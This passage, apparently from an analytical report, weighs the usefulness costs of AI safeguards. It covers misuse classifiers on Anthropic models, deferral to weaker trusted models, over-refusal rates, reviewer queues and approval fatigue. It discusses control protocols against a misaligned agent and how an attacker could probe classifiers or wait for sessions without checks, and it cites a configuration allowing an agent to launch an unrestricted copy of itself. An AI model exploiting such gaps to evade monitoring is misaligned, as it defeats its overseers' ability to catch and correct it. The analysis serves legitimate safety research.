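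Anthropic's explanation is thus a developer's own account of the drawbacks of assuming an informed attacker. A hidden safeguard only has to work against people who don't know when it fires, and making it visible requires more development time or causes more false alarms. Anthropic didn't quantify either effect. The 0.03% is a share of all traffic, not a false positive rate, and after the reversal Anthropic told Goldman only that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

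The strongest attacker wouldn't have stayed uninformed for long. Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, so a rival laboratory could have tested Fable 5 on problems with known solutions and watched for a drop in quality. Unlike a random audit, a classifier applies much the same rule every day until the company retrains it, so whatever an attacker learns remains useful.

Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned." Lambert objected less to the visible filters; Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls them frustrating but accepts that Anthropic is within its power to impose them. Others worried that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities properly, since a poor result might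 come from the safeguard. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned that "secret sabotage" would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to protect a monopoly.

Some of the criticism would also apply to a visible safeguard. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that scientists who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

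The number of false alarms understates how much hidden safeguards harm honest users. A user who sees a block can reword the request, try another model or complain, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. If a visible false alarm wastes five minutes and a hidden one wastes an eight-hour day, the hidden safeguard has to produce about 100 times fewer false alarms to waste the same amount of time. Users also can't report false alarms they don't notice, so the developer loses a source of corrections. And once people know that some answers are deliberately weakened, they have reason to doubt any poor answer, including the vast majority that no safeguard has affected.

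### What the published rates count

According to Anthropic's figures, its safeguards fired less often over the five months after launch, apart from a setback in July. Each figure measures something different.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Launch of Fable 5 | Safeguards fire in under 5% of sessions | All sessions on all subjects |
| July | New cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding | None given |
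| August | New biology rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Company testing across its products |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session | Users of the coding tool Claude Code, compared with the previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | Early testing in three products, compared with Fable 5.1 |

The launch figure is an average over everyone, and the burden was very uneven. Suppose 3% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers interrupted nearly all of them. The overall rate could still have been under 5%, but biologists would hardly have been able to use the model for their work. Longer sessions are also more likely to be interrupted. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of honest actions, independently of one another, it would interrupt about 40% of sessions with 50 actions but only 1% of sessions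 with one. As people give agents longer tasks, the share of interrupted sessions can rise even if the classifier stays the same.

In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its testing. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement as 85% fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description is narrower and fits the change better. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) lists the everyday uses that benefited, such as interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms. Professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so the update helped doctors far more than drug developers.

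Anthropic also uses the 60% figure for two different measures. The September announcement mentions 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, and later around 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. Only mistaken interventions are false positives, so both statements can be true if nearly all interventions were mistakes, or if the correct ones fell by the same proportion. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported more cautiously that some users could see roughly 60% fewer.

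Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* breaks down Fable 5.2's overall 55% drop in blocks by subject, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If those were the only two subjects, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. This estimate is rough because the classifiers also cover other kinds of misuse and the percentages are rounded.

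These reductions can't be reliably multiplied to get a total. Two cuts of 60% in cybersecurity would leave 16% of the original blocks, and cuts of 85% and 40% in biology would leave 9%, but the figures in each pair may not measure the same thing. In cybersecurity, the September figure covers one product and the November figure covers three. The September comparison may also start from the stricter July classifier, in which case part of the improvement only undid the earlier setback. In biology, the first cut may apply only to elementary questions, while the second applies to all biology blocks.

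Users also change what they ask. Someone who stops asking Fable about biology or switches to a competitor no longer adds to the count. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. A falling rate could therefore mean that the safeguards have improved or that the people they bothered most have left. The figures don't show which, although they leave little doubt that Anthropic was trying to reduce false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that even after the September changes, Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

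### Better detection or a narrower ban

A developer can reduce blocks by using a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which can lower the false positive rate without lowering the catch rate. The developer can also keep the same classifier and raise the threshold for blocking, which lets more attacks through, or decide that some requests it used to forbid are acceptable. These changes look the same in a count of blocks, but they have very different effects on safety.

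Anthropic narrowed the ban for Fable 5.1, letting the model find software vulnerabilities but not write code that exploits them, and attributes part of the 60% reduction to this change. The August biology update combined a narrower ban with better detection. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on the new rules. It reports that the new version better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones and still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. That is reassuring, but without catch rates from before and after the update, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update weakened protection.

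Fable 5.2 is the best evidence of improved detection. Its classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, and Anthropic considers them as robust as those in Fable 5.1. If that judgment is right, more than half of the remaining blocks came from an imprecise detector, and a developer could have removed them without reducing safety or assuming a weaker attacker.

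Checking suspicious requests twice can improve detection. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how Claude Opus 5 does this for cybersecurity. A small program monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the text itself. Suppose the first check catches 99% of attacks and flags 5% of honest requests. If the second check confirms 96% of those attacks but only a fifth of the false alarms, together they catch 95% of attacks and block 1% of honest requests. The second check takes more compute, but it has to run on only about one request in 20. Opus 5 also has looser restrictions than Fable 5 had at launch, since it allows users to scan source code for vulnerabilities and doesn't send biology questions to another model. Its lower rate of interventions therefore reflects both the two-stage check and the looser restrictions.

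What a developer needs to forbid also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. For Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, Anthropic needs to forbid less, even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but today it would get the lowest rating because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

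The definition of the ban also determines what counts as a mistake. In describing Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as blocked uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. Blocking a penetration tester who has a client's written permission doesn't count, because Anthropic intends to block penetration testing. The work is still honest, and blocking it reduces usefulness as much as a classifier error would. Anthropic could eliminate every false positive by this definition and still block a great deal of honest work.

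Even a better classifier can't tell the tester from a criminal if both send the same request. Only information from outside the request can help, such as who is asking and who authorized the work. Anthropic planned to keep blocking high-risk dual-use requests to Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. Its verification programs now let approved security and life science professionals apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in their fields. Vetting makes attackers rarer among the people who get access, so the company can accept a lower catch rate for that group and block less of the group's work. Honest users who can't get approval still face the threshold that Anthropic set with skilled attackers in mind.

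## Handing work to a weaker trusted model

When a classifier flags an honest request to Fable 5 and a weaker model answers instead, the user loses only the difference in quality between the two answers. With deferral, the coding agent's company would likewise get somewhat worse results on the changes its monitor flags.

The requirements for trusting the weaker model depend on the threat. If the threat is people misusing a public service, the model only has to be too unskilled to help them much. If the threat is a misaligned agent, the company also has to believe that the weaker model won't sabotage the work.

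### What a handover costs

Let s be the strong model's average score on some body of work, w the weaker model's score, and q the share of the work that the company hands over. Usefulness is then

U = (1 − q)s + qw = s − q(s − w)

If the strong model completes 80% of tasks and the weaker one 60%, handing a tenth of the work to the weaker model reduces the completion rate to 78%. In general, a company that hands over a share q of the work loses the same share of the strong model's advantage, however large that advantage is.

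The formula is accurate only if the flagged work is typical, and often it isn't. Developers aim their classifiers at the areas where a model's new abilities are most dangerous, and those tend to be areas where it is well ahead of older models. Anthropic's support article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes one such case. Opus 5 answers biology questions itself, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it has to hand over sensitive questions in fields such as virology. If the strong model leads by 20 points on average but by 50 on flagged tasks, handing over a tenth of the work lowers the overall score by 5 points instead of 2. The formula can also overestimate the loss, because a false alarm on an elementary question barely lowers the score when both models can answer it correctly.

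Anthropic has published enough figures to check the formula on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% without the extra safeguards, and Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model, scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard fired and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. The formula gives 86.9% for that mixture, a loss of 1.1 points, but Fable 5 scored 84.3%, a loss of 3.7. Divided among only the trials that Opus 4.8 took over, that loss is about 18 points per trial, more than three times the average gap of 5.3 points between the two models.

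The flagged tasks may have been the ones where Mythos 5 had its largest lead. Opus 4.8 also had to continue work that another model had begun, which may be harder than starting fresh. Scores from a few hundred trials can be off by a point or two, so chance could explain part of the excess.

A large gap between the models does little harm if the safeguards rarely fire. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 11.1 points, but Fable 5 finished only 0.3 points behind Mythos 5. ProgramBench, by contrast, asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, which Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block. This makes q equal to 1, so users of Fable 5 get none of the strong model's advantage, and Anthropic didn't report a separate score for Fable 5.

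### Small rates over long tasks

An agent can trigger a handover at any step of a task. If each step independently has a chance r of triggering one, the share of n-step tasks with at least one handover is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated attacks. At a 1% chance per step, 63% of 100-step tasks include a handover. At 0.1%, about 10% of 100-step tasks do, but the share rises to 63% for 1,000-step tasks. To keep the share below 5% for 1,000-step tasks, a developer would need a rate of about one step in 20,000.

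How much this costs depends on what happens after the first handover. If the strong model resumes after the flagged step, the weaker one does only a share r of the work. If the weaker model keeps the task, it does much more:

| Chance of a handover per step | Steps in the task | Tasks with a handover | Steps done by the weaker model, if it keeps the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 5% |
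| 1% | 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 5% | 100 | 99% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

In the earlier example of a service with a million actions a day, raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% increased the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. On 100-step tasks, the same change would raise the weaker model's share of the steps from 37% to 81%. A developer that tunes for a stronger attacker could therefore end up using its best model for only a small share of the steps in long tasks.

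For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic leaves the weaker model in place for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user does, the safeguards may trigger again because the flagged text is still in the conversation. A developer that expects persistent attackers has a reason to accept this drawback, because if the strong model returned automatically, an attacker could reword the flagged step and continue.

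Real flags aren't independent from step to step. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that no user typed can trigger a flag. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on several biology benchmarks most of the model's refusals came after it had begun its analysis, and in the median case it had already run four commands. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, recorded handovers on only 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, its benchmark of real-world office work. Because flags cluster in certain tasks, fewer tasks are affected than the formula implies for the same average flag rate, but some of those tasks trigger flags repeatedly.

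### Independent tests of Fable 5

Outside testers had no access to Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the safeguards, so they couldn't compare the two. They also had to decide whether an answer from Opus 4.8 should count toward Fable 5's score.

Artificial Analysis (2026) counted those answers in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks. About 8% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Fable 5 still ranked first with 64.9, about five points ahead of the best model from any other company. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of tasks and outscored it by just over seven points. If the deferral formula holds there, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score by about 0.7 points. The true loss could be higher, since the formula again assumes the two models differ as much on flagged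 questions as on the rest.

Agents' Last Exam tests long tasks whose results can be checked. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5's safeguards intervened on about 35% of its tasks, often because they mistook science for something dangerous. Opus 4.8 then took over partway through. The evaluators searched the logs to separate these tasks from the ones that Fable 5 had done alone:

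| Agents' Last Exam | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Tasks Fable 5 completed without a handover | 22.8% |
| Tasks handed over to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| All Fable 5 tasks | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8 used alone | 15.8% |

The safeguards selected tasks by subject, and the science tasks they selected may have been harder or easier than the others for any model, so the 5.2-point difference between the first two rows doesn't measure the loss from deferral. The article appears to give the 15.8% for the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself, so the 17.6% doesn't show that a task with a handover goes better than one that Opus 4.8 does alone. Measuring the loss would require running Fable 5 without safeguards on the tasks it had to hand over.

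The figures are also inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest 22.8%, the overall rate would be 21.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were handed to the weaker model, so the evaluators probably counted the 35% on a different basis.

### One model under different safeguards

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026 as one model with two sets of safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic's system card lists 660 trials for Mythos 5.1 and 990 for Fable 5.1, with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. The 5.1-point gap is therefore about twice its own standard error, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points. The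 previous generation showed a similar pattern on the same benchmark, with 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5.

Anthropic's description of the test in the card doesn't explain the gap. According to the Italian trade publication Cybersecurity360, the company attributes it mainly to tasks on which the cybersecurity safeguards intervened. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) adds that an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards was responsible and that Anthropic expected the released version to narrow the gap. If so, the 5.1-point gap overstates what users of Fable 5.1 lose on this kind of work.

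Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* found a larger effect by comparing the model's June scores with those from July, when it returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, its score fell roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss came from debugging tasks based on the records that running software produces, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. Scores on building software fell two points, and scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

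Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, so Fable 5's lead over it shrank from about 20 points to 9.5. By the deferral formula, the new classifier would have had to hand over about half the work to cause that drop. Mercor doesn't report how much it handed over. The classifier may have flagged that many tasks, or each handover may have lost more than the average gap between the models, as on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In either case, a change that Anthropic made after a single reported bypass removed about half of Fable 5's advantage on this benchmark.

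### Why deferral costs less than refusal

If the company refuses flagged work instead of handing it over, usefulness falls to (1 − q)s. Handing it over adds qw, so it is better whenever the weaker model's work has any value.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the testing company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the model often refused questions related to biology and cybersecurity. It also scored Fable 5 with every refusal counted as a failure, and it did the same for the newer model in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026):

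| Benchmark | Model | Score with deferral | Score if handovers count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The 37.6-point difference, which comes from figures in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Without any of these safeguards, Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test. The two testers used different settings, but the comparison suggests that deferral lowered the score on these questions by about a point, while refusal would have lowered it by nearly 39.

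On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks involved a handover. Judging by the scores, about 16% of those tasks succeeded, compared with 42% of the others. Deferral still more than doubled the overall score compared with counting the handed-over tasks as failures. Averages can hide this difference. On the Vals Index, which combines results from several fields, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

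Deferral can be worse than refusal if the weaker model gives a wrong answer that someone relies on. The risk is greater when the user doesn't notice the switch. In June, Anthropic's coding tool recorded handovers in a separate log entry, not in the answer. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic now shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until they decide what to do.

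Deferral can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges separately for the second model's answer, though it gives a credit for part of the added expense. In some categories, including biology, it also charges for requests that it blocks before the first model writes anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A scientist with an honest question may then pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer because Anthropic expects organized attackers. The company says it charges for these blocked requests only in the categories where false positives are rarest.

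Some requests get no answer from the weaker model. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning instead of passing them on, and Opus 4.8 may refuse a request that a stronger model has passed to it.

### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, as it stood in June 2026, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. It also used classifiers to look for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

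Some of these checks applied to whole accounts. A flagged user could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, but OpenAI acknowledged that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases. Even if account-level checks affect few users, each of them can lose the strong model's full advantage, including on work unrelated to security. Checks on individual requests leave that work with the strong model, but they also let an attacker keep trying new wordings against it. With an account-level check, a failed attempt can lose the attacker access to the strong model, at least if they can't easily open new accounts.

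OpenAI made the rerouting visible in its request logs and was adding notices to its products, along with a way to report mistakes. It has since released several newer models, including GPT-6.2 in November, and may handle suspicious requests to them differently.

### When the gap between the models widens

Handing a fixed share of work to a weaker model lowers the overall completion rate in proportion to the gap between the two models' completion rates. Suppose the weaker model completes 60% of tasks and the company hands over a tenth of the work. If the strong model improves from 70% to 90%, the loss grows from one percentage point to three. Handing over tasks that only the strong model can complete is no better than refusing them.

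The gap between the stronger and weaker models depends heavily on the kind of work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5.1 at 66 on its Intelligence Index and Opus 5, one of Fable's two fallback models, at 63. The fallback models produced about 4% of the output, so the loss on this index was probably small. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research, Anthropic reports 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.0% for Opus 5. Handing a tenth of such work to Opus 5 would lower the score by about 2.4 points, compared with 0.3 on the index.

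A developer worried about misuse can keep the gap between the two models small by upgrading the weaker one. A fallback model with a given level of hacking skill adds little danger once attackers can get that skill elsewhere. For sensitive biology questions sent to Opus 5.5, Anthropic already uses Opus 5 as the fallback instead of Opus 4.8.

Upgrading the trusted model is harder to justify if the threat is the company's own agent. The company trusted the weaker model partly because it couldn't plan clever sabotage, and a better replacement might be able to. If the company assumes that any sufficiently capable model could be the strongest attacker, it can never give the trusted role to a model above that level, and it loses more by deferring to the trusted model with each new generation of the strong model. A company could recover part of that loss by using evidence about how a particular newer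 model behaves to justify trusting it, but the evidence would have to be right.

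## Delay, approval prompts and tired reviewers

Oversight can reduce usefulness even when the strong model does all the work and nobody rejects any of it. Changes wait for a reviewer, people interrupt their work to answer the agent's permission requests, and narrow permissions keep the agent away from files and networks it needs. The calculations so far also rely on reviewers recognizing every attack they examine. Overloaded reviewers often miss attacks, so a strict protocol that gives them too much to review can reduce safety as well as slow the work.

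### Waiting for a reviewer

Suppose flagged changes reach a single reviewer at random moments, λ of them an hour on average. The reviewer takes them in order and can handle μ an hour. Review times follow the exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. The average time from flag to decision is then

T = 1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour spends three minutes on each, but the wait soon becomes much longer than that:

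| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to clear a case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 hours |

Raising a reviewer's load from 18 cases an hour to 19.5 adds 8% to the work but quadruples the wait. At 20 or more, the backlog grows without limit. The reviewer can't use quiet minutes to work on cases that haven't arrived yet, and with little spare time, a busy spell takes hours to clear.

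A small change in the monitor's threshold can cause this. If the company's agents take 200 actions an hour and the separation is 3, the reviewer gets about 17.5 flags an hour at a 95% catch rate, and each takes 24 minutes on average to clear, including the wait. At 95.5%, the average is 75 minutes. At 96%, flags arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them.

The exact times depend on how much reviews vary in length. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review begins:

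W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, m is the average review time, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The exponential distribution has a c of 1, which gives a wait of 27 minutes at 18 cases an hour. The wait would be half as long if every review took exactly three minutes, and much longer if a few reviews took all afternoon, because every case behind them would have to wait too.

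The company could hire a second, equally fast reviewer to share the queue. This would cut the two-hour wait in the last row to about four minutes, but both reviewers would then be idle about half the time. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, concludes that a company has to choose its staffing and its rule for sending cases to people together. It also compares the wait with the time in which someone can still undo an action cheaply. If flagged actions take effect while they wait for review, a review that comes after that time is too late to help.

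Automated checks can also cause delays. OpenAI runs an extra safety check on some cybersecurity and biology requests to its GPT-5.6 models, and the user waits until it finishes. If an account has recently sent many requests that looked risky, the check may temporarily apply to all of that account's requests to some models, whatever the subject. The user can wait or retry with a faster model, which avoids the delay but incurs the loss from deferring to a less capable model.

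### Interruptions and narrow permissions

Coding agents often work in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands, and it needs the user's approval for anything else, including network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 went beyond the sandbox and would each have interrupted the user under manual approval.

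That is one action in 14. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who has to approve such requests can't start a large task and walk away. If the user goes home for the night, the agent may stop a few minutes later and do nothing until morning.

Answering the prompts takes time too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, 720 requests would take just over an hour and a half. This excludes the time people need to get back to their own work after each interruption and the time the agent spends waiting for them.

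Users can avoid some interruptions by ruling out classes of action in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners who use AI agents. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a machine. Such limits don't depend on anyone's attention, and they hold unless an attacker can break them. But someone else then has to do whatever the agent isn't allowed to do. Sandboxes also need upkeep. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

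### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which is rarely a reason to reject a single command.

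A better test is to show people a command they ought to reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user decides on permission requests, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

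Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just six commands that the classifier allowed.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic and others call this decline approval fatigue. Some of it may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Fatigue also can't fully explain the low catch rate, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

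Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making that product the default. But it published the raw counts, an outside vendor recorded the decisions, and the testers didn't know what to look for, so there is little reason to doubt that people in this setting missed most of the dangerous commands. It is less certain how well the result applies to ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something broke, so engineers guarding their own systems might do better. The commands were also "clearly dangerous," which probably helped the classifier, and a capable attacker would avoid commands like that. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, found that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorized actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The researchers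 caution against comparing that figure directly with Anthropic's results on ordinary use.

Other evidence also suggests that many people don't examine each prompt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse.

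Prompts also seem to reduce output. Among Anthropic's team and enterprise customers, users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If the prompts caused the whole difference, approving by hand would reduce a team's output by a fifth. But people who choose auto mode may already be heavier users, and the number of code changes doesn't measure their value.

### When a stricter rule lowers safety

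If the catch rate is c and reviewers recognize a share r of the attacks they see, the protocol stops a share c × r of all attacks. Raising c produces more flags, which can lower r.

With a monitor whose separation is 3, raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% can increase the share of attacks stopped by at most a tenth, but it multiplies false alarms by nearly six. If reviewers recognized 80% of flagged attacks before the change, the protocol stopped 72% of all attacks. To stop as many after the change, reviewers would still have to recognize 73% of flagged attacks, which allows a relative fall of only 9%. In Anthropic's test, the rate fell by about 70% between the start of a session and the prompts after the fiftieth.

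Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this tradeoff using 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the chance of recognizing a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to 20%.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer gets everything |
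|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending everything to the reviewer is less safe than holding back about a third of the actions. This result follows from the assumption about how quickly reviewers tire, which Turan didn't measure in real people, so the percentages don't predict how an actual team would perform. But the simulation shows that fatigue can cancel the benefit of extra review even when the monitor and the attacker stay the same.

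Scrutiny can fall even when reviewers aren't tired. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one case delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to keep work moving examines fewer cases as the queue grows. Drafts that look moderately risky go through unread, and even the riskiest get less time. This is a sensible response to the backlog, but it reduces scrutiny when the monitor is flagging the most drafts.

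Users can also switch the checks off. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of the rules covered any program in a common language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff. One configuration file always allowed the agent to start a copy of itself with no restrictions.

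*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. The study attributes this choice to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have to answer. Users often give that reason themselves, though these figures don't prove that the number of prompts caused the choice. Employees get around burdensome office security rules in much the same way.

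A stricter rule can lose its benefit if even a small share of users turn off the checks. If one user in ten does so in response to the increase from 90% to 99%, and attacks are equally likely in every session, the monitor catches 89% of attacks overall, slightly fewer than before. The users who keep the checks on also lose more time, so the company loses both safety and usefulness. The strongest attacker would do better still by waiting for a session with no checks, where the stricter rule provides no protection.

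A developer comparing protocols has to account for the workload each one creates for reviewers. A protocol that reaches the required safety on paper may fall short under that workload, against a realistic attacker as well as the strongest one.

Some users who stop approving each step still pay attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. Watching the overall work may be a better use of their attention than answering every prompt, but this approach is riskier when a single action can do lasting harm before the user notices.

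### Would more reviewers solve the problem?

One objection is that the evidence comes mostly from people who answer prompts in the middle of other work. A company could instead employ dedicated reviewers, limit their caseload and give them regular breaks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, training them in which errors to expect, and choosing reviewers who have the right expertise and don't benefit from approving the work.

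The reply is right in principle, because more staff raise the point at which stricter review backfires. In Turan's simulation, increasing the reviewer's capacity from 10 cases to 50 reduces misses under full review from 69% to 39%. By the same formula, a team that could handle all 125 actions without tiring would miss nothing, so stricter review would always be safer.

Yan's experiment gives some support. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Those who decided on every action saw only 18 requests, each in plain language, and blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task. This is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task, so participants often had reason to refuse. Some of those seven were also fairly harmless, such as phoning the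 airport to confirm a flight.

The same experiment suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Another group set standing rules, which reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 11. This group approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

Dedicated reviewers would also see very few real attacks among the false alarms, and hiring more people wouldn't change that ratio. Just keeping reviewers fresh wouldn't help much either, because Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even at the start of a session. The company would need people who understand the code and have time to work out what a command does.

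That kind of review is expensive. The 301 hours of daily auditing in the earlier example would take 38 people working eight-hour days. If each person stopped after 50 five-minute audits a day to stay alert, the developer would need about 72 people.

If a company limits reviewers' hours without hiring more reviewers, work waits longer for review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output where mistakes are costly, shows that such a cap keeps reviewers' workload manageable but doesn't stop the backlog from growing. If the work keeps increasing while the cap stays fixed, the company can review only a shrinking share of it. The output of AI agents can grow much faster than a company can train reviewers, so hiring may not keep up for long.

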